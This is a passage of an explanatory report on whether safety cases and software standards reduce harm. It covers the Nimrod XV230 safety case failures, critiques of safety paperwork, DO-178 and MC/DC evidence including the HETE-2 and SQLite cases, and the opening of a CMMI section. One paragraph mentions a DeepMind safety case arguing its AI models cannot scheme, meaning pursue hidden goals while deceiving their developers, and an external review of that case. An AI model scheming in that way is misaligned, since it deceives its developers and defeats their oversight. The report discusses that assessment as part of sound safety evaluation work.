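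The customer and the adviser could have found this out by reading the reports. The MOD team put a relatively junior person in charge of the project and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. Haddon-Cave recalled in a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

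The MOD team then had to assess the outstanding hazards itself, and it classed H73 as "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader later said that they had graded an explosion in the dry bay "improbable" and that a higher grade would have required further action. In *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures.

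The safety case also contained false statements about the aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority lists several that concern the fire.

| Statement in the safety case | Actual state of the aircraft | Who would probably have known |
|---|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the bay | The bay had neither | Maintainers |
| The cross-feed duct was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout the flight, to supply the air-conditioning pack | Flight crews |
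| Insulation kept the outside of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others | Maintainers |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | There were 30 such leaks a year in 1988, and one a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 | Maintainers |

Anyone who compared the leak estimate with the maintenance records would have seen that the estimate was wrong. At one leak per million flying hours, 30 leaks in a year would take 30 million flying hours, or more than 3,400 aircraft flying nonstop. The estimate may have been for each coupling, but even with 100 couplings per aircraft (a hypothetical figure), 30 leaks would take about 34 aircraft flying nonstop all year.

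The staff at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, could have corrected these statements, but very few of them knew that the safety case existed, and none had helped write it. The only computer terminal with full access to it was at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton.

### The review's causes and recommendations

Haddon-Cave thought that work on the safety case was undermined from the start by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People therefore saw the safety case as a write-up of something they thought they already knew.

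Thirty years without such a fire is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose the fleet had flown 400,000 hours in that time (an invented figure). If the true rate were one catastrophic fire per 130,000 hours, the fleet would have had about a 5% chance of flying that long without one. The aircraft had also changed, since its permanent refuelling equipment was only about 12 years old when the work began, and the RAF was using its Nimrods more heavily than before.

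Haddon-Cave also blamed organisational changes and budget cuts at the MOD after a defence review in 1998. The organisation that supported the aircraft had to cut its costs by 20% in five years. A 1998 report on the Nimrod had warned that shrinking resources and growing demands could threaten safety, but the ministry paid too little attention to it. Delays to the replacement aircraft kept XV230 flying past its planned retirement date. In November 2004, part of the ducting burst on another Nimrod, which he thought should have been a "wake up call". Staff were still working on the safety case and could have reconsidered H73.

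Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. His conclusion is fairly convincing, even though people tend to overrate missed opportunities in hindsight, because the safety case's writers had already identified the hazard, H73. Preventing the accident would have required them to assess it properly and someone to act on the result.

He recommended that the MOD keep safety cases but write them in-house, with front-line crews and maintainers playing a major part. Each type of aircraft would have one concise safety case and one risk register for its whole life. He wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" to remind people that they were for managing risk rather than assuming safety. He also called for an independent military regulator and for changes to personnel, procurement and the treatment of ageing aircraft. That December, in the statement *Nimrod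 Review* (2009), he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations.

The new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, began work in April 2010 and has struggled to fix the problem. According to its manual, safety cases are "all too often" just stores of evidence, with nothing to connect the evidence to a claim about safety. Its audits found that people had a poor understanding of how to develop and use safety cases.

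### Sociological explanations

A well-known explanation for this kind of paperwork comes from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many formal procedures because outsiders expect them, whether or not the procedures help with the work. People keep these procedures separate from the work to avoid disrupting it. They also avoid close inspection, which would reveal the gap, and assume in good faith that everyone else is doing their job properly.

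The handover fits this description closely, since the MOD team relied on BAE Systems and QinetiQ, and QinetiQ relied on BAE Systems. But in Meyer and Rowan's account, keeping the paperwork separate generally protects work that people know how to do. Nimrod crews knew how to fly and maintain the aircraft, but the danger was in its design, and keeping the analysis away from them meant that nobody found it. Their article is a theoretical argument with examples, such as schools. It helps explain why organisations produce ceremonial documents but gives no way to predict which documents will be ceremonial.

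In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors increasingly inspect an organisation's systems of control instead of its work, and that organisations respond by creating systems that are easy to inspect. His evidence is mainly British examples from areas such as finance, universities and medicine. Haddon-Cave found similar complaints in the Ladbroke Grove rail crash inquiry, where a former railway inspector testified that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground.

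Power's account fits military safety cases in general better than it fits the Nimrod. Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case a "tick-box" exercise, but people had not completed even the routine steps. The MOD team never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case. Even the shallow kind of audit that Power criticised, in which someone counts the hazards and checks how many are closed, would have shown that 40% were open.

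The sociologist Lee Clarke's *Mission Improbable* (1999) describes "fantasy documents", which are plans for disasters that nobody knows how to manage, such as a very large oil spill or a nuclear war. Planners use them to persuade the public that experts have the danger under control. The fire suppression system that XV230 didn't have would fit in such a plan. But Clarke's planners lacked relevant experience, while the RAF had decades of maintenance records and crews who used the duct on every flight. The Nimrod safety case also had few readers to persuade. Clarke chose several of his case studies because the plans were implausible, so they can't show how common such documents are.

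*Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes safety activities that reassure people even when the reassurance is unwarranted, and this is the idea that best fits the Nimrod. An activity is probative if it could change what people believe about a system's safety, for instance by revealing a danger.

Suppose an engineer is 90% confident that a design is safe, and analysts then conclude that it is. Let *a* be the chance that they would conclude this about a safe design, and *b* the chance that they would conclude it about an unsafe one. By Bayes' rule, the engineer's confidence should become 0.9*a* / (0.9*a* + 0.1*b*). If *a* is 99% and *b* is 20%, confidence should rise to about 98%. If *b* is instead 98%, because the analysts would call almost any design safe, confidence should barely move from 90%. People who haven't seen how the analysts worked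 may become much more confident anyway.

Almost nothing in the Nimrod safety case seems to have been able to change anyone's mind. People who already believed the aircraft was safe could see an open hazard as unfinished paperwork, and when the MOD team had to classify hazard H73, they called it tolerable. But it is much easier to see after an accident that people would have accepted any result. To notice this beforehand, a manager would have to ask what finding would lead the team to ground or modify the aircraft, and worry if nobody could name one.

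### Safety clutter and the field studies

In 2018, Andrew Rae, David Provan and colleagues introduced the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents and activities that exist in the name of safety but don't make operational work safer. An Australian position paper on construction, from RMIT University, adopts their definition. In a related article, Rae and Provan distinguished safety work, which is everything an organisation does for the sake of safety, from the safety of work, which is how well the organisation protects people from harm. An organisation can do more safety work, partly to satisfy regulators and customers, without making the work safer.

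According to the 2018 study, clutter builds up because adding a safety activity is easier than removing one. myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it* quotes a passage saying that people in all the organisations studied could add activities without having to provide evidence that they worked. Managers look responsible when they add a form after an accident, but risk being blamed for the next accident if they remove one.

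Recent research in construction found the same pattern, as AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) describes. After a serious incident, companies often introduced broad requirements and applied them to work where the risk wasn't present. Obsolete practices survived by habit. One safety coordinator said of a generic policy that "it does not match what we actually do now". Construction companies worry about bloated safety systems but are still reluctant to remove anything, writes Lingard, in *What is safety clutter, really?*

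These studies have an advantage over the sociological accounts because they draw on evidence from people at work, most of whom had not just been through a disaster. But what people consider useless isn't always useless. The crews at Kinloss might well have called the Nimrod safety case clutter if someone had told them about it, and in the form it took they would have been right. Yet scrapping it would have lost the best chance of finding the fire risk. The studies also don't compare accident rates before and after a company removes its clutter, so they can't show that doing so makes anyone safer. More generally, Rae, Provan and colleagues (2020) complain in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* that their field is stagnating for lack of empirical progress.

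### The case for writing it down

Despite his criticism, Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable tools in modern risk management" if people use them properly, as aids to thinking. An engineer who has to write down why a fire in the dry bay is unlikely must find out how often the couplings leak and whether the duct is hot. Verocel's engineers similarly found hundreds of faults in finished code while writing its requirements. But most of this benefit goes to the writer, so if a contractor writes the safety case, the people who fly the aircraft don't learn what the contractor does. Executives at the Ladbroke Grove inquiry said their employees' contributions to safety cases had been surprisingly valuable.

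A document that nobody reads today may still be read later. The ministry's current guidance, MOD's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), gives high staff turnover and poor corporate memory as reasons for keeping written records of safety decisions. It adds that courts give written evidence more weight than spoken testimony. Investigators need records too. BAE Systems had recorded H73 in the safety case as open and unclassified, so Haddon-Cave could show that people had known about the hazard and failed to assess it. Without that record, they could have said that nobody had thought of it. Such records make it harder for an organisation to avoid responsibility and help others learn from the accident. That is a good reason to keep even a neglected document, provided nobody mistakes it for evidence of safety.

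The strongest argument for compulsory documents is that without them, people might not do the analysis at all. The Nimrod's design flaws had gone uncorrected for 12 to 32 years when work on its safety case began. Crews and mechanics dealt with fuel leaks one at a time, and it was nobody's job to ask what would happen if fuel reached the duct. The safety case created that job, although BAE Systems did it badly. The regulation was only partly responsible, because work on the safety case began more than a year before the regulation came into force. The Military Aviation Authority's manual points out that a safety case reduces risk only if someone acts on its findings.

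A late safety case needs a different approach from one written alongside the design. Haddon-Cave agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York that trying to reconstruct the case engineers should have written decades earlier is counterproductive. They advised starting with the hazards of the aircraft as it operates today, then checking how well each is controlled and deciding what to fix first. Kelly had also warned that if a late analysis finds a serious problem, redesign may be too expensive, and the safety case may become a defence of the existing design instead.

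The 2024 guidance follows much of this advice. If an old system has no safety case, the project should review its likely risks from the top down, using accident and defect records and even anecdotes. The Nimrod's leak records alone would have cast doubt on its safety case. But the guidance also tells staff that most, "and most likely all", of the hazards of equipment at this stage should already have been identified and dealt with. Staff must still record and assess the hazards whether or not this has happened. But the guidance shouldn't encourage this belief in people who are about to look for hazards, since people at the MOD and BAE Systems believed much the same about the Nimrod.

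### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), she argues that they invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what you already believe. An engineer who has to argue that a system is safe will naturally collect reasons why it is. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, because they are then more likely to find the ways it can fail. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms echo Haddon-Cave's, and the Nimrod safety case is a good example of what she criticizes.

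She also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. According to *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, this claim attracted a good deal of attention after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The higher rates are weak evidence against safety cases, because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous with or without them. Britain required its offshore industry to adopt safety cases after 167 people died on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988. If governments impose safety cases on industries that have had disasters, those industries will tend to have bad accident records whether or not safety cases work. A better test would compare the same industry before and after the change, or in countries with different rules, although other reforms usually arrive at the same time.

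Supporters accept part of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the premise that engineers only ever produce safety cases at the end of development, but regard confirmation bias as a credible risk. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further, writing that researchers have shown that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible. Haddon-Cave's new name for safety cases is partly a response to the same problem. McDermid and Kelly similarly want authors to argue that "the risks are controlled" and to point out where they are not, a modest change in wording that allows authors to report bad news.

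Supporters can also argue that a written argument gives critics something definite to attack, whereas DO-178C leaves most of its argument for safety implicit. But a written argument helps only if critics read and understand it. *DesCert* (2022) warns that no evaluator would have the resources to find every flaw in a safety case that covered all the ways an accident can happen. It also argues that the Nimrod safety case distracted from the simple requirement to keep fuel away from anything that could ignite it.

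Outside readers can find some faults in a safety case just by reading it. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its AI models were unable to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden goals while deceiving their developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) notes that the safety case did not define the system the models would be part of. It was also meant to remain valid for the models' "immediate successors" within four months, but gave no measurable criterion for when it would stop being valid. An equally careful outsider reading the Nimrod safety case would have found the open hazards, but probably not the missing fire suppression system, because noticing that required knowledge of the aircraft.

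Neither side has good data on whether safety cases prevent accidents. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) calls the evidence for their benefits inconclusive. Habli and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether most other safety activities, including many that could replace safety cases, are effective or worth their cost.

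## Does DO-178 compliance reduce defects?

Nobody has measured how much DO-178 helps. Airliners are very safe and nearly all their software is assessed against the standard, but companies keep their defect records private. The public evidence consists of accident records, one comparison of two software levels, a few studies of MC/DC, and the experience of a database project that adopted the standard's testing criteria.

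### Four meanings of "works"

In 2014, Graydon and Holloway organised a workshop on how to assess standards for safety-critical software. They found no agreed definition of what it means for a standard to work, and sorted the participants' ideas into four groups.

| A standard works if | Evidence that would support this |
|---|---|
| It limits the uncertainty in a claim, such as "this software behaves safely" | Measured failure or defect rates for certified software |
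| Developers make fewer mistakes of certain known kinds, or catch more of them | Fewer such mistakes than in similar projects without the standard |
| It makes developers more competent, or keeps incompetent ones out | Better-informed developers, or weak firms giving up |
| It gives certifiers the power to block or improve unsafe systems | Cases in which a certifier's objection led to a safer design |

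The first definition matters most to someone deciding whether an aircraft should fly, but Graydon and Holloway say too little is known to judge any standard by it. The second is closest to the question of whether compliance reduces defects.

Under the other two definitions, a standard could work even if nobody found a fault by writing its documents. A company that can't produce evidence for 66 objectives may also be unfit to write flight-control software. Several participants thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards. If so, a study of those teams would find no benefit, even if the standard was keeping the worst teams out of the business.

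### A good record with several explanations

Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, wrote that the standard appeared to work very well. More than 22,000 certified jets were in service, and investigators had never attributed the loss of one carrying passengers to a software failure. Daniels, who had worked on the FAA's reverse-engineering research, called this "a comforting and surprising result". He worried that if nobody knows why the standard works, companies trying to save money might drop something essential.

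Accidents are too rare to confirm the failure rates that the software levels are based on. Suppose 500 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for ten years, and software causes no crashes. After those 15 million hours, we can be 95% confident only that the rate of crashes caused by software is below about 3 in 15 million, or 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That limit is 200 times the 10⁻⁹ per hour figure for catastrophic failures.

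There is also no comparison group, because no modern airliners have uncertified flight-control software. Graydon and Holloway point out that nobody has even measured the correlation between compliance and safety. Measuring it would be hard, because the standard has gone through several editions and some assessors are reportedly more lenient than others.

Careful companies could explain much of the safety record. According to Rushby, only a few firms develop aircraft systems, and most have long experience and a strong safety culture. Aircraft designs change slowly, manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus work closely with their suppliers, and investigators study every accident. Rushby worried that companies were outsourcing software to places without this tradition and supervising the work less closely. If the record got worse while the standard stayed the same, that would suggest that the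 earlier record had depended largely on these other factors.

Pilots also prevent software faults from becoming accidents. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) describes a Boeing 777 flight from Perth in August 2005. One of the aircraft's accelerometers had failed. The unit that processed its readings had recorded the failure, but a software flaw stopped the unit from rechecking the accelerometer's status after a power cycle. The instruments indicated both that the aircraft was flying too fast and that it was close to stalling. The aircraft climbed 2,000 feet before the pilot regained control and returned safely to Perth. A count of crashes would not include this flight, which Daniels cites as a sign that aviation may have relied less on automation than people suppose.

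If certified software often had faults that pilots could not handle, there would have been many more crashes. The safety record is good evidence that the standard, the companies, backup systems and pilots work as a whole, but it can't show how much each contributes.

### Rushby's estimate

Rushby tried to get more out of the record with a simple model. He calls software perfect if it will never have a safety failure, however long it is in use. Software can be correct without being perfect, because correct software only has to meet its written requirements, which may be wrong. A perfect program never fails, so:

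P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

Rushby knew of one accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents that involved software. These programs had flown far fewer than a billion hours, so he guessed that recent software fails about once in 10 million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour), or more often. Developers also do extensive system testing on aircraft, which earns no credit under DO-178B. He thought this testing might be enough to show that even an imperfect program fails less than once in a thousand hours (10⁻³). Dividing 10⁻⁷ by 10⁻³ gives 10⁻⁴, so about one Level A program in 10,000 would be imperfect.

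That result depends heavily on how often imperfect programs fail, which nobody has measured. If they fail only once in a million hours, the same overall failure rate means one program in ten is imperfect (10⁻⁷ / 10⁻⁶). This seems more plausible, given that Daniels calls even Level A software "far from defect-free". Rushby offered only a rough sketch, and it combines the effects of DO-178B with those of everything else the companies do.

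### Correct code and unsafe requirements

Daniels made his statement about passenger jets before the two 737 MAX crashes, in which MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. MCAS did what Boeing had designed it to do, so the crashes provide little evidence about whether DO-178 prevents coding errors. They do show that software can meet its requirements and still cause a catastrophe.

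Whether to call them software failures depends partly on the definition, and the same problem affects the earlier record. In a fatal accident in 1993, an Airbus A320 ran off a wet runway in Warsaw. The wheels had skidded instead of turning, so the control software did not detect the landing and kept the pilot from slowing down. Daniels mentions this accident but doesn't count it as a software failure, because the software followed its requirements. That definition is reasonable for judging DO-178, whose objectives concern correctness, though a passenger would probably use a broader one.

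Rushby concluded from incident reports and anecdotal evidence that essentially all failures of flight software come from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. This could be a sign that DO-178 is very good at removing programming errors, and Daniels does consider its requirements-based testing a strength. It is weaker evidence for the standard if coding errors seldom kill people in general, and bad requirements do seem to be the bigger problem in other fields too. The National Research Council cites a study of fatal accidents in which bugs accounted for only 3% of the failures due to software developers' mistakes.

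Rushby thinks the weak point is the step from system requirements to high-level software requirements, where errors get through even though DO-178B has an objective for checking that step. He suggests extending safety analysis into the software requirements, so that engineers check whether each requirement matches the one above it and also ask what the software must never do.

### Comparing Level A with Level B

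Comparing the software levels can test the standard without an uncertified comparison group. If Level A's extra objectives help, Level A software should have fewer defects than Level B software. Daniels found no public data on the defect rate at Level A or on differences between the levels. He could cite only one comparison, by Andy German of the defence company QinetiQ, in CrossTalk (2003), a journal of defence software engineering. German's article grew out of a conference paper, German and Mooney's *Air vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt* (2001).

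German reported on British military experience with static analysis and found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B code. In static analysis, engineers examine code without running it, looking for problems such as a variable that the program reads before setting it. The systems analysed ranged from 3,000 to 300,000 lines of code and included flight control, engine control and anti-skid brakes.

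This result concerns only a small part of DO-178B, because Level A adds only MC/DC and more independent checking to the Level B requirements. If both groups of programs met the other 65 objectives, comparing them can't show what effect those objectives have.

An anomaly is also different from a failure. German says that about 1% of the anomalies had safety implications, and that even the most extensive testing does not remove the anomalies static analysis finds. MC/DC tests could therefore have removed many other errors without affecting his comparison. But this does not easily explain the "surprising amounts of dead code" he found at both levels. Coverage analysis is supposed to expose code that no test can reach, so somebody on these projects seems to have done that analysis badly or ignored its results.

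The article doesn't give anomaly rates for each level or the number of programs German compared. The number matters because a small study can easily miss a large difference. Suppose Level B programs average 10 serious defects and Level A programs average 5, with a standard deviation at each level equal to its average. A researcher would need about 40 programs at each level to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

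German did publish anomaly rates by programming language.

| Language | Average lines of code per anomaly |
|---|---|
| C | 6 to 38 |
| Pascal | 20 |
| Ada | 40 |
| SPARK, a restricted form of Ada designed for analysis | 250 |

German gives half a million lines of safety-critical code as typical for a military aircraft. At the average rate for Ada, that much code would contain 12,500 anomalies. If 1% of anomalies affect safety, 125 of these would, compared with 20 at SPARK's rate. The language may not explain the whole difference, because the best teams may have chosen SPARK, or teams may have used it for simpler programs. DO-178B lets a project use any of these languages at any level, so anomaly rates may differ more between two projects at the same level than they do on average between Level A and Level B. For this reason, Graydon and Holloway suggest also studying the "recipes" that companies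 follow to meet a standard, such as a particular combination of language, reviews and tests.

### What MC/DC tests find

Suppose a program should raise a warning if either smoke detector, front or rear, has triggered and the system is on. The code has one decision, (front or rear) and on, with three conditions. Four tests are enough for MC/DC.

| Test | Front detector | Rear detector | System on | Warning |
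|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | No |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the front detector, so they show that it can change the outcome. Tests 2 and 3 do the same for the rear detector, and tests 1 and 4 for the switch. Level B requires only decision coverage, which means the whole decision must be true in at least one test and false in at least one other, so tests 1 and 2 would be enough. A decision with *n* independent conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, compared with 2ⁿ to try every combination. With ten conditions, that is 11 tests instead of 1,024.

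Suppose the programmer typed the door sensor's name instead of the rear smoke detector's. Tests 1 and 2 pass if the door is closed. To meet MC/DC, the tester must add a test in which the door sensor alone changes the outcome. The warning then comes on without any smoke, and the tester notices the mistake. But if the programmer left out the rear detector, MC/DC won't reveal the omission, because it measures only conditions in the code. The tester would have to get test 3 from the requirement.

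In *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, Dupuy and Leveson (2000) tested the software that controlled the orientation of HETE-2, a scientific satellite that MIT was building for NASA. The software was about 6,000 lines of C. They first tested its functions without regard to the structure of the code, then measured which parts of the code those tests had covered and added tests until they reached full MC/DC.

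The functional tests found several errors, including a threshold that was 1,000 times too large. The added tests found more. An early version of the software used a single variable to record whether the solar paddles were stowed (0) or deployed (1). The programmers later gave each of the four paddles its own bit, so the value for all four deployed became 15, but parts of the code still checked for 1. After deployment, the software would have used the wrong figures for the satellite's mass distribution. The right and wrong figures were too similar for the functional tests to reveal the mistake.

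Another added test crashed the program by selecting an invalid magnetometer. Another exposed a design weakness. When one sun sensor reported an error, the software ignored all the sun sensors, which made sense for a brief interruption but not for a permanent failure. The coverage analysis also revealed unreachable code and error checks that the specification didn't mention. MC/DC therefore served all three purposes that Rushby identified for it.

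The coverage work took about 40% of the testing time. Dupuy and Leveson concluded that it was worth doing and that a weaker criterion would not have been enough, but their evidence for the second conclusion is thin. They describe one problem that only MC/DC would have revealed and say it would have caused no damage. Decision coverage could also have caught the paddle error, though they note that this depended on a detail of how the programmer wrote the decision.

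Their functional tests were also less thorough than DO-178B requires. For instance, they simulated no errors on the connection to the sensors, although the standard requires tests of abnormal inputs. A compliant project might have found some of these faults before measuring coverage. Dupuy and Leveson call the study one data point.

The HETE-2 satellite study and German's comparison are compatible. The HETE-2 study is good evidence that measuring coverage and filling the gaps finds real errors that ordinary tests miss. German compared programs that had all had some coverage analysis, so his result suggests only that moving from decision coverage to MC/DC adds little. The HETE-2 study's results for that step are consistent with his.

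Engineers in the industry were sceptical too. In a 1999 survey quoted by the National Research Council, 59% of respondents said that MC/DC testing rarely revealed errors and 12% said that it never did. Three-quarters said that the cost and time it required were substantial or nearly prohibitive. These answers may understate the benefit, because engineers who find a mistake while making the requirements detailed enough for MC/DC may not credit the tests. The testing may also be worth the expense, even if it rarely finds an error, if an error it finds could bring down an aircraft.

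Programmers can also make MC/DC less demanding by rewriting the code. In the smoke example, one line could compute whether either detector has triggered, and the next could combine the result with the switch. Tests 1 and 2, plus a test with only the rear detector triggered and the system off, then satisfy MC/DC for each line, but none of the three tests checks that the rear detector can raise a warning. Two programs can therefore both reach 100% MC/DC after quite different amounts of testing. In the HETE-2 software, only 11% of decisions had more than one condition, and for the rest MC/DC required no more than decision coverage.

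### The National Research Council and Rushby

The National Research Council accepted that avionics software has an excellent record, but said this alone was not evidence that any of DO-178B's processes are necessary or cost-effective. It used MC/DC as its example, inferring from German and Mooney's results that MC/DC does not significantly increase the chance of detecting the serious defects that remain. That inference goes too far, because German and Mooney counted what static analysis found, and tests mostly find other problems.

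The council did think the standard might help indirectly. People who write flight software know that lives depend on it, and a demanding standard may encourage them to work carefully and accept criticism. It may also drive out less skilled engineers. An engineer at a large computer company told the council's committee that managers had become more willing to consider better practices because they had to spend money on safety anyway. Graydon and Holloway's third definition covers this kind of benefit, which a study of individual objectives would miss.

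The council contrasted aviation with computer security, where it called certification "a dismal failure". Under the Common Criteria, a software company typically hires a contractor to write the necessary documents and tests, and a separate team of evaluators reads them. Microsoft spent many millions of dollars on an evaluation of Windows 2000 that continued for about three years after the product's release. Its successor, Windows Server 2003, had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities before anyone had evaluated it. Microsoft, which had used measures such as static analysis during development, attributed the improvement to fewer coding errors. The evaluation did not examine the code at that level of detail.

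This comparison covers only two versions of one product, and a member of the council's committee had taken part in it at Microsoft. But it is a clear case of a company paying for certification and getting its reduction in defects from something else. DO-178 should reduce defects more than the Common Criteria did here, because it requires people to review the code and test it against its requirements. How much more depends on whether they do that work or only produce the records.

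Rushby was more favourable, concluding that certification under DO-178B "does seem to be effective". He thought this was probably because the standard's requirements reflect experience and companies follow them diligently, though the industry's culture and conservatism may also contribute. He added that nobody knows exactly how well certification works, or why. He and the council agree on most of the facts, but the council wanted evidence for each expensive process, while Rushby was judging the standard as a whole.

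The difference matters when somebody proposes dropping an objective. Daniels would want evidence that the objective is unnecessary, because removing the wrong one could cause an accident. That is a sensible default for software that can destroy an aircraft. But keeping an ineffective objective can also reduce safety if it takes time that engineers could spend on the requirements, where most of the known failures began.

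### SQLite and its aviation-grade tests

The most interesting evidence from outside aviation comes from SQLite, a small open-source database that runs inside other programs. CoRecursive's *The Untold Story of SQLite* says it is in web browsers, phones and commercial aircraft. SQLite's creator, Richard Hipp, built a set of tests that reached full MC/DC on code already in use on Android phones.

In an interview published by DNSFilter, Hipp recalled that the job took a year of long days, six days a week. The "constant stream of bugs" from Android then stopped, and he was shocked at how well the tests had worked. In a 2019 interview that Willison (2025) quotes, Hipp said that the number of bugs had "dropped to a trickle". The tests also let the small team make major changes quickly, because they were confident they would notice if something broke. He estimated that they spent about half their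 time writing new tests.

That is a large effect, reported by someone who knows the code better than anyone, but Hipp was describing bug reports and gave no counts. The program's main author also gave the code close attention during that year of work. And the developers do much more testing than MC/DC requires. They also simulate power failures, memory shortages and disk errors, according to SQLite's account of its testing. The project has 590 times as much test code as program code.

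SQLite's developers followed only part of DO-178B. Slides from a talk by SQLite (2009) describe the standard's 21 outputs as "mostly reports". SQLite's *Quality Management* plan credits DO-178B with the best ratio of usefulness to paperwork among quality standards, but adds that the developers omitted much of the required documentation and kept only the parts that improve quality. They retained written requirements and links from requirements to tests. Their experience suggests that a project can get much of the benefit without most of the documents, but it is not evidence that a project could do without requirements.

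Full MC/DC did not remove all the bugs in SQLite. Fuzzers, which feed a program random inputs, had been in use for decades, but SQLite's developers say they were not effective at finding bugs until a better kind appeared in 2014. The new kind tracks which paths the program takes and keeps any input that produces new behaviour, to alter it further. These fuzzers found many problems in SQLite, including crashes and a few wrong answers, even though the tests already covered every branch of the core code. The developers now run their own fuzzer on about half a billion cases a day.

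The SQLite developers think MC/DC may have made this problem worse because it discourages defensive code. For example, a function might check that a number is within range even though earlier code has checked it. No test can make the second check fail, so it shows up as a gap in coverage, and a programmer may delete it. If a damaged file later gets a bad number past the first check, the function will use it. SQLite's developers keep such checks and mark them so that the coverage tool ignores them. They think MC/DC helps make software reliable in normal use, while fuzzing helps it resist attack. Avionics software usually has fewer attackers, but a failing sensor can also send it unexpected values.

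SQLite's experience with static analysis is another reason to be cautious about German's results. The developers found only a few bugs with static analysis, and introduced more than that while changing code to remove compiler warnings. Their tools were less thorough than the analyses of military software, but a program can clearly have many anomalies and few failures, or the reverse.

Hipp also said that a rival database, PostgreSQL, has few bugs without this level of testing. Its developers rely on elaborate peer review and avoid changing old code that works. Rushby describes the aircraft industry similarly, with experienced companies making changes slowly. PostgreSQL's example makes it more plausible that caution alone could produce much of aviation's good record.

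### The experiment that nobody has run

Daniels proposed an experiment to separate the effects of the software levels. One team would verify existing open-source software, such as the encryption library OpenSSL, to Level D. Another would verify the same software to Level C, then do the extra work for Level B, and finally for Level A. The researchers would count the defects found and the effort spent at each step.

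SQLite's developers did something like the last step, but not the earlier ones, and they didn't publish how many defects they found. In a proper experiment, researchers could find, for example, 40 defects through the work for Level C, another five through Level B and one more through Level A. They would need several teams at each level, because with only one they couldn't tell whether a difference came from the level or the people.

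Even then, the experiment would measure only how well DO-178 exposes faults in finished code, not whether developers make fewer mistakes when they follow the standard from the start. OpenSSL was not written to DO-178, so the teams would probably have to derive many of the requirements from the code. Verocel's engineers did this kind of work on commercial software and found hundreds of serious errors, but they had no control group.

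Researchers have previously tried to study whether standards work. Graydon and Holloway cite NASA's Guidance and Control Software project, which Kelly Hayhurst presented in 1998 as a framework for small-scale experiments in software engineering, but they found little compelling evidence that the standards are effective.

Graydon and Holloway also explain why better data is hard to get. Companies fear that their defect records would help competitors or people suing them. Records from different companies may not be comparable, since one company may log every defect and another only those found after the first round of testing. Professional engineers rarely have time to take part in experiments, and results from students may not apply to them. Graydon and Holloway suggest that a trusted intermediary could collect and anonymise companies' data, and that employers could donate some of their engineers'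 time.

Twelve years after Daniels made his proposal, nobody appears to have run the experiment or published defect rates by software level. The FAA and EASA could start by publishing, without company names, the number of open problems that reviewers already examine at a project's final review, for each software level, along with program sizes. Those figures would cover only defects developers already knew about, so the authorities would also need to count the faults airlines report in service.

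## CMMI: how appraisals are passed and whether higher levels go with fewer defects

Researchers have published defect figures by maturity level for CMMI and its predecessor, the Capability Maturity Model (CMM). Unlike a DO-178C software level, a maturity level applies to an organisation rather than a program, so a company at the highest level can still deliver a bad program.

In TechTarget's interview *CMMI*, Bill Curtis, who co-wrote the CMM, traces the idea to IBM. Its managers asked Watts Humphrey why some of the company's development centres did well while others got into trouble, and he concluded that the good ones had a better process. Humphrey then moved to the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that the US Department of Defense sponsors. *Can you trust software capability evaluations?* (O'Connell, 2000) explains that the department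 had lost time and money by misjudging which contractors could develop software, and it wanted a way to tell in advance.

CMMI replaced the CMM in 2002 and kept its five levels. The CMMI Institute, part of the professional association ISACA, now runs it. ISACA says that more than 19,000 organisations have used the model. The table shows the original CMM's levels, based on the list in *An Empirical Review of Software Process Assessments* (El Emam and Goldenson, 1999).

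| Level | How the organisation works | Some of the practices the CMM required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Projects depend on competent people and heroic effort | None |
| 2 | Managers plan and track each project | Requirements management, project planning, configuration management |
| 3 | Projects share a standard process, and staff have training in it | Training programme, peer reviews, coordination between groups |
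| 4 | Staff measure the process and the quality of its products | Quantitative process management, software quality management |
| 5 | Staff use the measurements to keep improving the process | Defect prevention, managed changes of process and technology |

### How an appraisal runs

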